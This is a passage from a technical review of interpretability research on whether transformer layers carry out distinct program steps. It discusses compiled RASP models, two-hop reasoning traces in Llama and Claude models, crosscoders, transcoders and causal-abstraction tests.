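In the five languages where extraction failed even though the model generalised well, the model depended on the nonlinear part of layer norm. A failed extraction therefore does not prove that the model runs no short program. The relation between extraction and generalisation to longer inputs was also less exact when the researchers retrained models from different random starting weights. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they extracted programs from two of ten models, although none of the ten generalised to the longest inputs.

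Another check gives stronger evidence that some models do not use a simple program. Six models were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on the longest inputs. When the researchers repeated the extraction using only inputs up to length 50, they could simplify three of these models but still not the other three. A model that gives the right answers may therefore not use the algorithm known to solve the task.

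The recovered programs for copying and sorting show how steps relate to layers. The copying model had two layers with one head each, and had to continue an input such as "14 23 6 9", followed by a separator, with the same four numbers. Its program has two main steps:

1. Copy the preceding token to each position. The position that holds 6 now also stores 23.
2. Find the position whose stored token matches the current one, and output the token there. After writing 23, the model finds the position that stores 23 and outputs 6.

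This is an induction head. Both steps need attention, the second reads the result of the first, and each layer has only one head, so the first must be in layer 1 and the second in layer 2. (Special rules for the separator start the copy.)

The sorting model had one layer. It attended to the numbers larger than the one it had just written, favouring the smallest of them, and an MLP selected the next number. `sort_unique` needs two layers because it places every number at once, whereas this model only has to find the next number at each step. The models that Weiss and colleagues trained used a third method, counting. Of the three, only `sort_unique` has a separate step for working out each number's final position.

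The extracted programs reveal less about layers in deeper models, because they do not record which layer performs each step. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting weights on the most-frequent-token task. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten models produced the same program. On the task of copying text in which each pair of neighbouring tokens is unique, seven models could be simplified, and they produced four different programs.

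Pruning can also hide redundancy. Suppose two layers of the four-layer model each counted the tokens and added half of the final logits. Removing one layer would halve every logit but leave the top token unchanged, and the comparison with the original model uses only the top token. The penalty on the number of connections encourages this cut. The KL term discourages it, but the researchers choose the shortest program that passes the 90% test. A three-line program therefore shows that one copy of the step is enough, but the trained model may have had more.

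### Layers that each perform one step of gradient descent

In some models, the program itself consists of successive corrections. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied transformers that fit a line to examples in their input. The model sees pairs of inputs x_j and labels y_j, then a new input x, and must predict its label. An ordinary program could do this by starting with a weight w of zero and repeatedly updating it by gradient descent on the squared error:

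`w ← w + η · Σ r_j · x_j,  where r_j = y_j − w·x_j`

Here r_j is the error that remains on example j, and η is the step size. The update changes the prediction for the new input by

`η · Σ r_j · (x_j·x)`

This update has the form of attention without the softmax, where the query is x, the keys are the x_j, and the values are the remaining errors. A single layer can apply the same update at the positions of the examples, which leaves their new errors in the residual stream for the next layer to use.

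Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.1. The correct prediction is 6.

| After layer | Weight w | Remaining errors | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 5.25 |

The weight never appears in the model, which stores only the errors and the prediction.

This network fits both accounts of depth because it refines one prediction and also runs a program with one operation per layer, where each operation depends on the errors left by the previous one. The usual experiments would detect only the refinement. Deleting a layer would change the prediction from 5.25 to 4.5. Swapping layers would have no effect, even if their step sizes differed, because they all correct towards the same target. This also holds with many input dimensions, as long as every layer uses the same examples.

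Running the three layers in parallel would give a different result from running them in sequence, because the second and third layers each need the error left by the layers before them. If all three read the original errors, each would add 3, and the prediction would be 9. Averaging their outputs instead of adding them would give 3.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer of attention without softmax made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Trained models with several layers predicted better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps. They behaved more like a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs x_j between steps, which makes the later steps more effective. Because the inputs in that variant differ from layer to layer, swapping two layers with different settings can change the answer.

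### What spare depth could change

Most of these models had few layers beyond the minimum, and many had none, so there were few places where training could put each step. The two-layer copying model could not have spread its first lookup over several layers, because its second lookup needed the other layer. Its success therefore does not show whether an 80-layer model would keep each step in one layer, spread it out or duplicate it.

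The experiments with spare layers don't show whether training keeps to one operation per layer when a model has more layers than it needs. The ten-layer models that solved L_3 had nine extra layers, but the tests measured only their accuracy. The four-layer model that found the most frequent token had three extra layers, and pruning could have removed any duplicates. To find out, researchers could train models of increasing depth on the same task and delete each layer in turn from the unpruned models. A few layers should remain indispensable at every depth if each operation stays in one layer. If training instead spreads the computation across layers, deleting a layer should do less damage as the models get deeper.

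Small models also have only one task to learn. Every training example for the copying model requires both lookups, so failing at either one raises the loss. In ordinary text, a long chain of dependent steps may matter for only a small fraction of tokens, and the layers that perform it must also contribute to every other kind of prediction. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that such a model contains short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have already found induction heads in real language models.

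## Multi-step reasoning inside pretrained language models

The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. A person would work this out in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. A language model that has to give the answer as its next token must compute it in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. It could take the same two steps, with later layers using the result of earlier ones. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from text that mentions both, and answer without identifying Texas. Researchers have no program to compare a pretrained model with, so they look for the intermediate result and test whether changing it changes the answer.

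### Induction heads

The induction head is the simplest known case of one layer depending on another's output. It searches through copies of preceding tokens made by a head in an earlier layer. In a deep model, the two heads can be in any layers as long as the copying head comes first. For example, the copying head could be in layer 2 and the induction head in layer 3 or layer 20.

An induction head needs only information in the text, but the question about Dallas also requires facts stored in the model's weights. The intermediate result therefore never appears as a word in the input.

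### Two-hop questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They generated 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tried to remove those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped this question for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". More than 70,000 questions remained for each of six models.

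For each model, they then selected between 172 and 656 questions where it correctly answered both the full question and the first hop asked separately. A second set contained questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer both hops separately.

The researchers used Patchscopes to find the bridge entity. It takes the residual stream from one position and layer and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. The model continues the text by naming and describing whatever the inserted vector represents. The researchers tried every layer as the insertion point, generated three continuations for each, and counted the entity as readable if any continuation was correct. The table gives the mean layer at which each entity first became readable in correctly answered questions.

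| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears at the end of the first hop before the answer appears at the last position. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the first hop, middle layers pass information to the last position, and later layers resolve the second hop there. They used three methods to look for the transfer. In one, they blocked attention between the two positions in seven consecutive layers and checked whether the answer changed. At least one method detected a transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions.

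The layer numbers are approximate. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 46–75% of these questions, and each mean covers only the cases where it succeeded. The second run also passes the inserted vector through more layers, which could complete a hop that the original run had not yet finished. In three of the six models, the bridge entity appears at "is" later than the answer does, but it should appear earlier if the model copied Lennon's identity to the last position and then looked up his spouse. The information may move in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode, or part of the second lookup may happen at "Imagine", where attention already has access to the words "The spouse of".

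### Moving a later state back

A model can fail a two-hop question even when it can answer both hops separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that this sometimes happens because the model resolves the first hop too late. Different layers store different facts, so if the model identifies Lennon only in layer 20, the layers that could supply his wife's name may already have run.

They tested this by back-patching. They saved the stream at one position in a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the saved stream at the same position in an earlier layer, so the information went through some of the layers twice. This produced the correct answer to 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

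A question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. A comparison with random changes of similar size would show how many rescues come from the number of attempts alone. The pattern of successes is more informative. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last position worked best from upper layers into lower ones, which left the model the most layers to finish the computation.

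Running layers twice could also help a model that refines its answer, because it would apply the same corrections again. Back-patching therefore supports the idea that the model ran out of useful layers, but not the idea that the missing work was a separate step. The evidence on timing is also mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right (at layer 11.9 instead of 8.9 in Llama 3 8B, for example). In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

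### Changing the intermediate result

Finding the bridge entity in the stream does not prove that the model uses it. A more direct test is to replace Texas with California inside the model and see whether the answer becomes Sacramento.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They started with an attribution graph, a method described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). It approximates the model's MLPs with a large set of interpretable features and traces how those features affect one another on a single prompt. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

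Because the graph describes an approximation, the researchers checked it by changing features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model give answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

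A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must have a route that goes through the state. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside it, and the swap does not show how much each route normally contributes. Suppose the two-step route adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. After the swap, the two-step route adds its 3 to "Sacramento" instead, and "Austin" keeps only the 2 from the shortcut. The answer changes, even though the shortcut supplied 40% of the original support for "Austin".

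The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as existence proofs. They group features by meaning and role, so "Texas" in a simplified graph can stand for features in several layers. The graph shows which steps depend on which, but it doesn't assign each step to a single layer.

### Intermediate results that other lenses miss

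Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested more questions and used a new lens to find the intermediate results. Their Jacobian lens transforms the stream before decoding it:

`JacobianLens(h_l) = LogitLens(J_l · h_l)`

The matrix J_l describes how a small change to the stream at layer l affects the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. The tuned lens instead fits its matrices to the model's final prediction.

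The difference matters for a question with the intermediate result "Mars" and the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it showed only meaningless fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onward, which pushed "Mars" down the ranking. Training a lens to predict the output can therefore hide intermediate steps.

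Across two-hop questions, the Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate result only modestly more often than the logit lens. Its advantage was larger on arithmetic with several operations and on questions in other languages. The Jacobian lens assigns one direction to each token, so it works poorly for concepts that span several tokens. For "photosynthesis", it showed only "phot".

The researchers also used these directions to change the intermediate result. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in the stream changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new intermediate result 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

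These swaps could change the answer directly, rather than through the intermediate result, if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate result with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate result took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate result before it has computed the answer.

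The same intermediate result can be the answer in one task and an input in another. A model was given a passage in Spanish and asked to name either the language or the currency used before the euro. Replacing the intermediate result "Spanish" with "French" changed the first answer to "French" and the second from "Peseta" to "Franc". Such swaps worked on essentially every trial across eight passages.

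Csordás and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no mechanism that sometimes produces an output directly and sometimes feeds into another high-level mechanism. The language experiment is close to an example, but it does not show that the same layers identify the language in both tasks.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that Llama and Qwen models use deeper layers for problems that require more steps. A model that works through a problem one step at a time should use deeper layers as the number of steps grows.

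Their first test, residual erasure, replaces the stream at one token position after a given layer with an average that contains no information specific to that token. The change in the answer's probabilities shows how deep into the network the model still uses that position. In a chain of arithmetic, the numbers for the last operation should matter in later layers than the numbers for the first. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and then stopped mattering together. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the network again showed no sign of useful computation. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they didn't use more layers for later operations than for earlier ones.

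For a more systematic test, the researchers calculated a depth score:

`d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l`

Here e_l is the importance of layer l, so the score is the average layer number weighted by importance. To measure a layer's importance, they skipped it at earlier token positions and recorded the effect on later ones. They used 20 random examples for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, and for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty.

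The result was different for models trained from scratch on arithmetic problems from the DeepMind Math dataset. All of these models used more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger when training measured the loss only on the answers, not on the largely unpredictable questions. It was also stronger in MoEUT, a design in which layers share weights, so an operation learned for an early layer is available in later layers too. If late layers in ordinary models lack facts that early layers store, as Biran and colleagues suggest, sharing weights would remove that obstacle.

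The finding is preliminary because the researchers compared these models by inspecting only four examples. A standard transformer that also learned to predict the questions still made little use of the second half of its layers. Even so, the experiment suggests that the standard architecture can run later steps in later layers, and that the training task affects whether it does. Fine-tuning an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same kind of arithmetic for 10,000 steps made it use more depth only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

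### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Residual erasure measures how long the model reads from a position, but the model can keep computing for many layers after it stops reading. Suppose an 80-layer model calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Attention could copy all four numbers to the last position by layer 40, and MLPs there could add in layer 50, multiply in layer 60 and add again in layer 70. Erasing any number's original position after layer 40 would have no effect, as in the Llama models, even though the model would still have to perform three operations in order.

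Gurnee and colleagues observed such a sequence in Claude Opus 4.5 on this problem. At the last position, the Jacobian lens showed 21 first, then 42, and finally 49. They confirmed this order with activation patching.

The depth score can miss steps for a related reason. It measures effects on later token positions, but the second hop of a two-hop question seems to happen at the last position of the question, where it directly determines the next token. Once that token is in the text, computation at later positions can use it with little need for the state that produced it. The layers that perform the second hop could therefore be essential to the answer but contribute little to the score.

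Averaging over layers makes an extra step harder to detect. Suppose each of the first 40 layers in an 80-layer model has an importance of 1 and each of the others has 0.1. The depth score is 24.1. If a harder question raises the importance of layer 50 to 1, the score rises only to 24.7. If the extra step instead raises the importance of layer 20 from 1 to 2, the score falls to 24.0. With 20 examples per level, variation between questions could hide differences this small.

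Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B depend little on one another, which is harder to reconcile with long chains of reasoning steps in those layers. However, they tested this on GSM8K, where solutions include their intermediate results. A model can read those results from the text and needs only a short computation for each new token.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this explanation. At each position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active directions of the Jacobian lens, except those for words the model was about to output. This hurt performance on GSM8K much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero but left performance on the MMLU exam almost unchanged. Tests on ordinary text or written solutions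 may therefore involve little internal multi-step reasoning, even if the model is capable of it.

The tracing studies have the opposite bias because they focus on cases where a chain is likely to be visible. Biran and colleagues filtered out likely shortcuts, Lindsey and colleagues presented graphs they could interpret, and Gurnee and colleagues first confirmed that the intermediate result appeared in their lens. None of these studies measures how often a model answers a multi-step question by working through the steps. They could also miss a computation whose intermediate result has no simple name.

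Filtering cannot remove every shortcut either. A model might have memorised an answer that it recalls only when "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" appear together, in which case neither shortened question would reveal it. The depth score uses random examples instead of filtered ones, but these can include questions that the model answers from memory or gets wrong. If most long questions are like this, the number of hops would have little effect on depth. The studies also used different models, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between Claude, Llama and Qwen.

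### How precisely the steps can be located

The order of the steps is well supported for two-hop questions that a model answers through an intermediate result. The strongest evidence comes from the swaps at different depths, because they test when the model uses each result rather than only when a lens can read it. There is less evidence for longer chains, and nobody has established that models usually answer such questions one step at a time.

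The location of each step is much less certain. In the arithmetic example, none of the three values was visible in the first third of Opus 4.5. They then rose through the ranking together and separated only at around 71% of the depth, so 49 was already rising before 21 reached first place. The later operations may have begun before the first was complete, or the lens may have picked up rough estimates of the answer. The gap between 21 and 42 reaching first place was about 8% of the depth, which is only about two of the 25 evenly spaced layers the researchers sampled.

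The start of the first step is even harder to locate. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity at an average of 14% of the depth in Pythia 12B and 34% in Llama 3 70B. In the Claude models, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise over the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers lack intermediate results or the lens cannot detect them. The evidence therefore places "identify the performer" in a range of layers at one token position and "find the spouse" in a later, possibly overlapping range at another.

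## What this means for assigning program steps to layers in a trained model

Suppose a model has to check whether a token is "x" and then use the result. The MLPs in layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 each make this check separately. If the token is "x", each adds 0.25 along the same direction in the residual stream, so the signal adds up to 1. Layer 8 reads the signal and performs the next step correctly if the signal is at least 0.5.

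| Layers deleted | Signal at layer 8 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | works |
| Any one of layers 3 to 6 | 0.75 | works |
| Any two | 0.5 | works |
| Any three | 0.25 | fails |

This model runs a program with two steps, but no single layer computes the first one. So the usual rules for assigning a step to a layer give different answers.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Result |
|---|---|
| First layer after which a decoder finds a signal of at least 0.2 | layer 3 |
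| The same, with a threshold of 0.5 | layer 4 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.9 | layer 6 |
| Layer whose deletion breaks the next step | none |
| Layer with the largest contribution | four-way tie |

In practice, measurement error would break the tie. If the measured contributions were 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.24, the last rule would choose layer 5, and it might choose another layer on different texts. Deleting layers in combination would reveal the step, but there are 82,160 ways to choose three layers from 80. Deleting only blocks of three consecutive layers would reduce this to 78 tests but would miss a step whose layers are further apart.

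### Ranges of layers with a required order

The simplest alternative is to assign the step to a range of layers, here 3 to 6. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain why such ranges could be common in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, two successive layers are almost parallel branches, though the later one also receives the earlier one's output. A model can therefore split one operation between them, which may be natural if it has more layers than the computation has steps.

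Steps that depend on each other still need an order, but their layer ranges can overlap. In the example, layer 8 needs only half of the signal. It would still work if it changed places with layer 5, because layers 3 and 4 would run before it, but it would fail if it changed places with layer 4, because only layer 3 would. So at least two of the four layers have to run before the next step, but it doesn't matter which two.

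A range can also be too wide to be informative, since "layers 1 to 80" would be correct for any step in an 80-layer model. A useful range is the smallest one that accounts for the whole variable. To find it, researchers have to measure the variable itself as well as the final answer. Deleting layers 3 to 5 is enough to break the next step, but the variable's remaining signal of 0.25 shows that layer 6 is also involved.

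The swaps on two-hop questions are evidence that one range of layers does its work before another, and causal tracing gives similar evidence for groups of layers. Neither method identifies every layer that helped to write a result. Deletion can also miss the layers at the edges of a range, because the remaining layers can compensate for a deleted one (self-repair).

### One feature, many layers

Researchers can also describe a model by its features and let each feature cover several layers. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If each layer has its own autoencoder, a feature that stays in the stream for ten layers appears in ten dictionaries, and researchers have to match up the entries.

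The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues uses one dictionary for all layers. It computes the activation of its features from every layer at once and then reconstructs each layer separately:

`f = ReLU( Σ_l E_l · h_l + b )`

`reconstruction of h_l = D_l · f + b_l`

Here h_l is the stream at layer l, and f lists the activations of all the features. E_l and D_l are learned matrices, and b and b_l are learned constants. Column i of D_l, written d_(l,i), is the direction that represents feature i at layer l, so one feature can point in different directions at different layers. Training minimises

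`Σ_l ‖h_l − reconstruction of h_l‖² + Σ_i f_i · Σ_l ‖d_(l,i)‖`

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many features.

In the four-layer example, the stream contains 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1 of the variable after layers 3 through 7. Separate autoencoders would need five dictionary entries for this, while a crosscoder can use a single feature whose directions have those lengths. The penalty is 3.5 either way, because it adds up the lengths. Merging therefore frees four dictionary entries for other features. The researchers also considered taking the square root of the summed squares, which would lower the merged feature's penalty to about 1.7 and reward merging directly.

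A crosscoder trained on an 18-layer language model had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, so the layers must share a lot of structure. However, the crosscoder needed up to about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and their directions drifted from layer to layer.

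A gradual rise in a feature's strength is consistent with several layers computing it together, but as the researchers point out, one layer could also compute the feature and the next amplify it. The decoder vector lengths may not even show which layers matter to the crosscoder. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders these lengths are spread evenly across layers, but one or two layers effectively determine each feature's activation.

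### Transcoders that can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder is closer to a description of computation because it predicts what the MLPs write. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used, each feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

`predicted MLP output at layer l = Σ_(k ≤ l) D_(k→l) · a_k`

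where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and D_(k→l) contains their output directions at layer l. Training minimises the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty,

`λ · Σ_i tanh( c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i )`

where λ and c are constants and d_i joins all the output directions of feature i into one long vector.

This penalty is lower when similar features are merged. Four separate features that each write 0.25 have a total length of 1. One feature that reads at layer 3 and writes 0.25 at each of layers 3 to 6 has a length of √(4 × 0.25²), or 0.5. For small activations the penalty is roughly proportional to length, so the merged feature's penalty is about half as large. The merged feature also describes the example well, since all four layers make the same check on the same token. But the graph would show it at layer 3, where it reads, which is not evidence that layer 3 alone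 makes the check.

The same incentive can remove a real dependency. Suppose the MLP in layer 10 reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", and the MLP in layer 20 reads "Texas" and writes "Austin", with each output having length 1. A faithful transcoder needs two features with a total length of 2. A single feature that reads "Dallas" at layer 10 and writes both outputs has a length of √2, or about 1.4. It predicts both MLPs' outputs correctly whenever "Texas" comes from "Dallas", but the graph no longer shows that "Austin" depends on "Texas".

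*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this failure in a toy model with a known computation. The transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties can favour this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

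In a program description, omitting a dependency between steps is worse than assigning a step to the wrong layer. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, a model with its MLPs replaced by the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For individual prompts, they add correction terms and keep the original attention patterns so that the outputs match exactly. They note that this does not guarantee the same mechanism. Checks such as the swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" therefore matter, since a graph without the link from state to capital would not have predicted that result.

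### Does a feature keep its layer?

Both kinds of dictionary would be easier to turn into a layer assignment if each feature always appeared at the same depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether features do this by training one autoencoder on the residual streams from every layer. Each layer's vector was a separate example, so the same dictionary entry could be active at any layer.

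On a single prompt, many entries were active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. This was unexpected because the residual stream preserves information, so entries were expected to switch on at some layer and stay on.

To quantify this, they treated an entry's activations as a distribution over layers and calculated its variance. Suppose an entry is active only at layer 5 for half of its tokens and only at layer 15 for the rest. The variance is 0 for any one token but 25 over all tokens. If the entry were equally active from layer 5 to layer 15 for every token, both variances would be 10. In the trained autoencoders, an entry's variance for a single token was around 1–10% of its variance over all tokens, so the models are closer to the first case.

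This counts against assigning a feature to one fixed layer. The layer may have to depend on the token, as it did in the small model that found paths through trees. But the method can also make a feature seem active at fewer layers than it is. In the main experiments, each vector activates only the 32 strongest entries, so an entry can drop out because others have grown. If a feature's direction drifts, a different entry may represent it at the next layer. Lawson and colleagues call this drift a significant obstacle. When they used tuned lenses to convert the layers to a more similar format, the results were qualitatively similar, although activity for single tokens spread over somewhat more layers.

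### Swapping a variable between inputs

Causal abstraction tests a program more directly. The researcher matches each variable in the program to a site in the model, such as the output of an MLP. If the match is right, changing the variable should affect the program's output in the same way that making the corresponding change at the site affects the model's output.

The standard change is activation patching, which copies activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) calls this an interchange intervention. In `frac_prevs`, let the base be "xacx" and the source "axxa". If we replace `is_x` in the program with its value for the source, 0, 1, 1, 0, the output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Patching MLP 1 of the compiled model gives the same output. Patching MLP 2 would leave the base output unchanged, so the test would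 reject a claim that MLP 2 computes `is_x`.

In the four-layer example, the site could be the variable's direction in the stream after a given layer. The swap replaces the signal built up to that point, but later layers still read the original token and add their own parts to it. In the table, "on" means the signal at layer 8 is at least 0.5.

| Swap after | Base "x", source not "x" | Base not "x", source "x" | Swap successful? |
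|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.75, stays on | 0.25, stays off | no |
| Layer 4 | 0.5, stays on | 0.5, turns on | in one direction |
| Layer 5 | 0.25, turns off | 0.75, turns on | yes |
| Layer 6 or 7 | 0, turns off | 1, turns on | yes |

The swap works from layer 5 until the next step reads the variable in layer 8. This shows where the variable is available, but not which layers wrote it. Researchers should swap in both directions, because a test in only one direction would put the boundary a layer too early here.

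The site can also be a set of components. Swapping the MLP outputs of layers 3 to 6 together always changes the variable correctly, while swapping any one alone never does. Swapping any three of the four also passes the test, because three are enough to turn the next step on or off, so five sets of layers pass in total. Sun and Toneva cite a general result by Méloux and colleagues that algorithms and sets of components match many-to-many. They also warn that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be the right description.

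### Steps inside a loop

For smooth refinement, the best program may be a loop. In the toy network that approaches 8, every layer carries out

`v = v + (8 − v)/2`

and the three layers run this line three times. If we delete layer 1, layer 2 carries out the first repetition instead of the second. The claim "layer 2 performs the second correction" is then false, but "each layer runs the body of the loop once" is still true.

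For loops that RASP does not allow, Lindner and colleagues point to a purely theoretical construction by Giannou and colleagues, in which looped transformers work as programmable computers.

The loop account is easy to test, because layers that run the same line should be interchangeable and replaceable. Most neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B were close to interchangeable in Garcia's tests. The tested pairs in Qwen3-8B were not, and replacing layers with copies of the centre layer ruined Llama 2's performance, so an exact loop does not describe the middle of either model. A loop whose settings vary from layer to layer might fit better. But a loop with completely different settings at every layer could fit any network, so the loop account is informative only if the layers share most of the rule.

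### Making compiled models more like trained ones

Researchers have tried to build models that have a known program but look more like trained ones. They could use these models to test whether a method can recover a program when the weights are less tidy than Tracr's.

Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled models with a learned matrix W, which maps the original stream into fewer dimensions. Each component applies W when it writes to the stream and the transpose of W when it reads. They trained only W, so that the compressed model would match the original model's output and its activations at every layer.

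For `frac_prevs`, six dimensions were enough to replace the original 14. In a model compressed to eight dimensions, the input feature for "x" and the two computed variables mostly kept separate dimensions. The compression matrix dropped the features for "a", "b" and "c", which the program does not need, and made the position features overlap.

The `sort_unique` model also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original model. The difference came from the variable that holds each number's target position. Tracr gives it one dimension per possible position, but the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The researchers conclude that the compiler's labels no longer describe the compressed model exactly.

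This compression changed how the model stored a variable but could not change which layer computed it, because all the other weights stayed fixed. It can therefore test whether a method works when features overlap, but not whether it works when a step is spread over several layers.

*InterpBench* contains 86 models that learn all their weights by gradient descent. The main training loss compares interchange interventions in a program and in the new model:

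`Σ Loss( program with V swapped, model with the site for V swapped )`

where V is a variable and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. On its own, this loss leaves a gap, because it never swaps components that have no matching variable. Those components can influence the answer, and in the experiments they often did. Gupta and colleagues closed the gap with a strictness loss, which swaps such a component and penalises any departure from the correct output. Another loss rewards correct answers without any swaps. They trained their 16 main models until every swap on the validation data had the intended result.

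The trained weights were distributed much more like an ordinary model's than Tracr's were. The models also responded more like ordinary ones when the researchers used an automatic method to choose which components to disable. But the training fixes which layer performs each step, because it matches each layer of the new model to the same layer of the compiled one and discourages other components from contributing.

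Even this training might not remove every redundant copy. As written, the strictness loss swaps one unmatched component at a time. If a program matched the variable in the four-layer example to layers 3 to 5, swapping layer 6 alone would never change the answer, so the loss would not penalise that layer's contribution. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing components outside their circuits with their average had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes did, which suggests the circuits may be incomplete. They note that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable because it gives the model unfamiliar values.

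Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, put programs into GPT-2-large, a pretrained language model with 36 layers. They fine-tuned it so that a linear map of its stream matched the stream of a compiled model, layer by layer. If the compiled model has k layers, the additional loss is

`(1/k) · Σ_i ( 1 − cos( mapped stream at layer i, compiled stream at layer i ) )`

They also trained on the task itself and penalised changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. After the last matched layer, they kept the part of the stream that encodes the program's variables and replaced the rest with values from another example. This pushed the model to rely on those variables.

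The model reached 99.9% accuracy at checking brackets, 99.2% at counting and 95.0% at adding. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same protection for general text did slightly better on all three. Adding noise to the program's part of the stream did much more harm than adding it to random directions, so the model uses that part. But testing whether each variable plays its intended role would require swapping the variables one at a time.

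Inputs unlike the training data were a harder test of whether the model had learned the program.

| Test | With the injected program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The compiled programs could not have handled every test of this kind, so a low score does not always mean that the model failed to learn the program. Even so, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the variables probably do not keep their meaning on inputs far from the training data. A match at every layer on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model will run the same program on unfamiliar ones.

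### Can methods tested on tidy models be trusted on untidy ones?

A method can work perfectly on compiled models and still fail on trained ones. Deleting one sublayer at a time identifies both working sublayers of `frac_prevs`, but none in the four-layer example. The method works on the first model because of a property that the second lacks.

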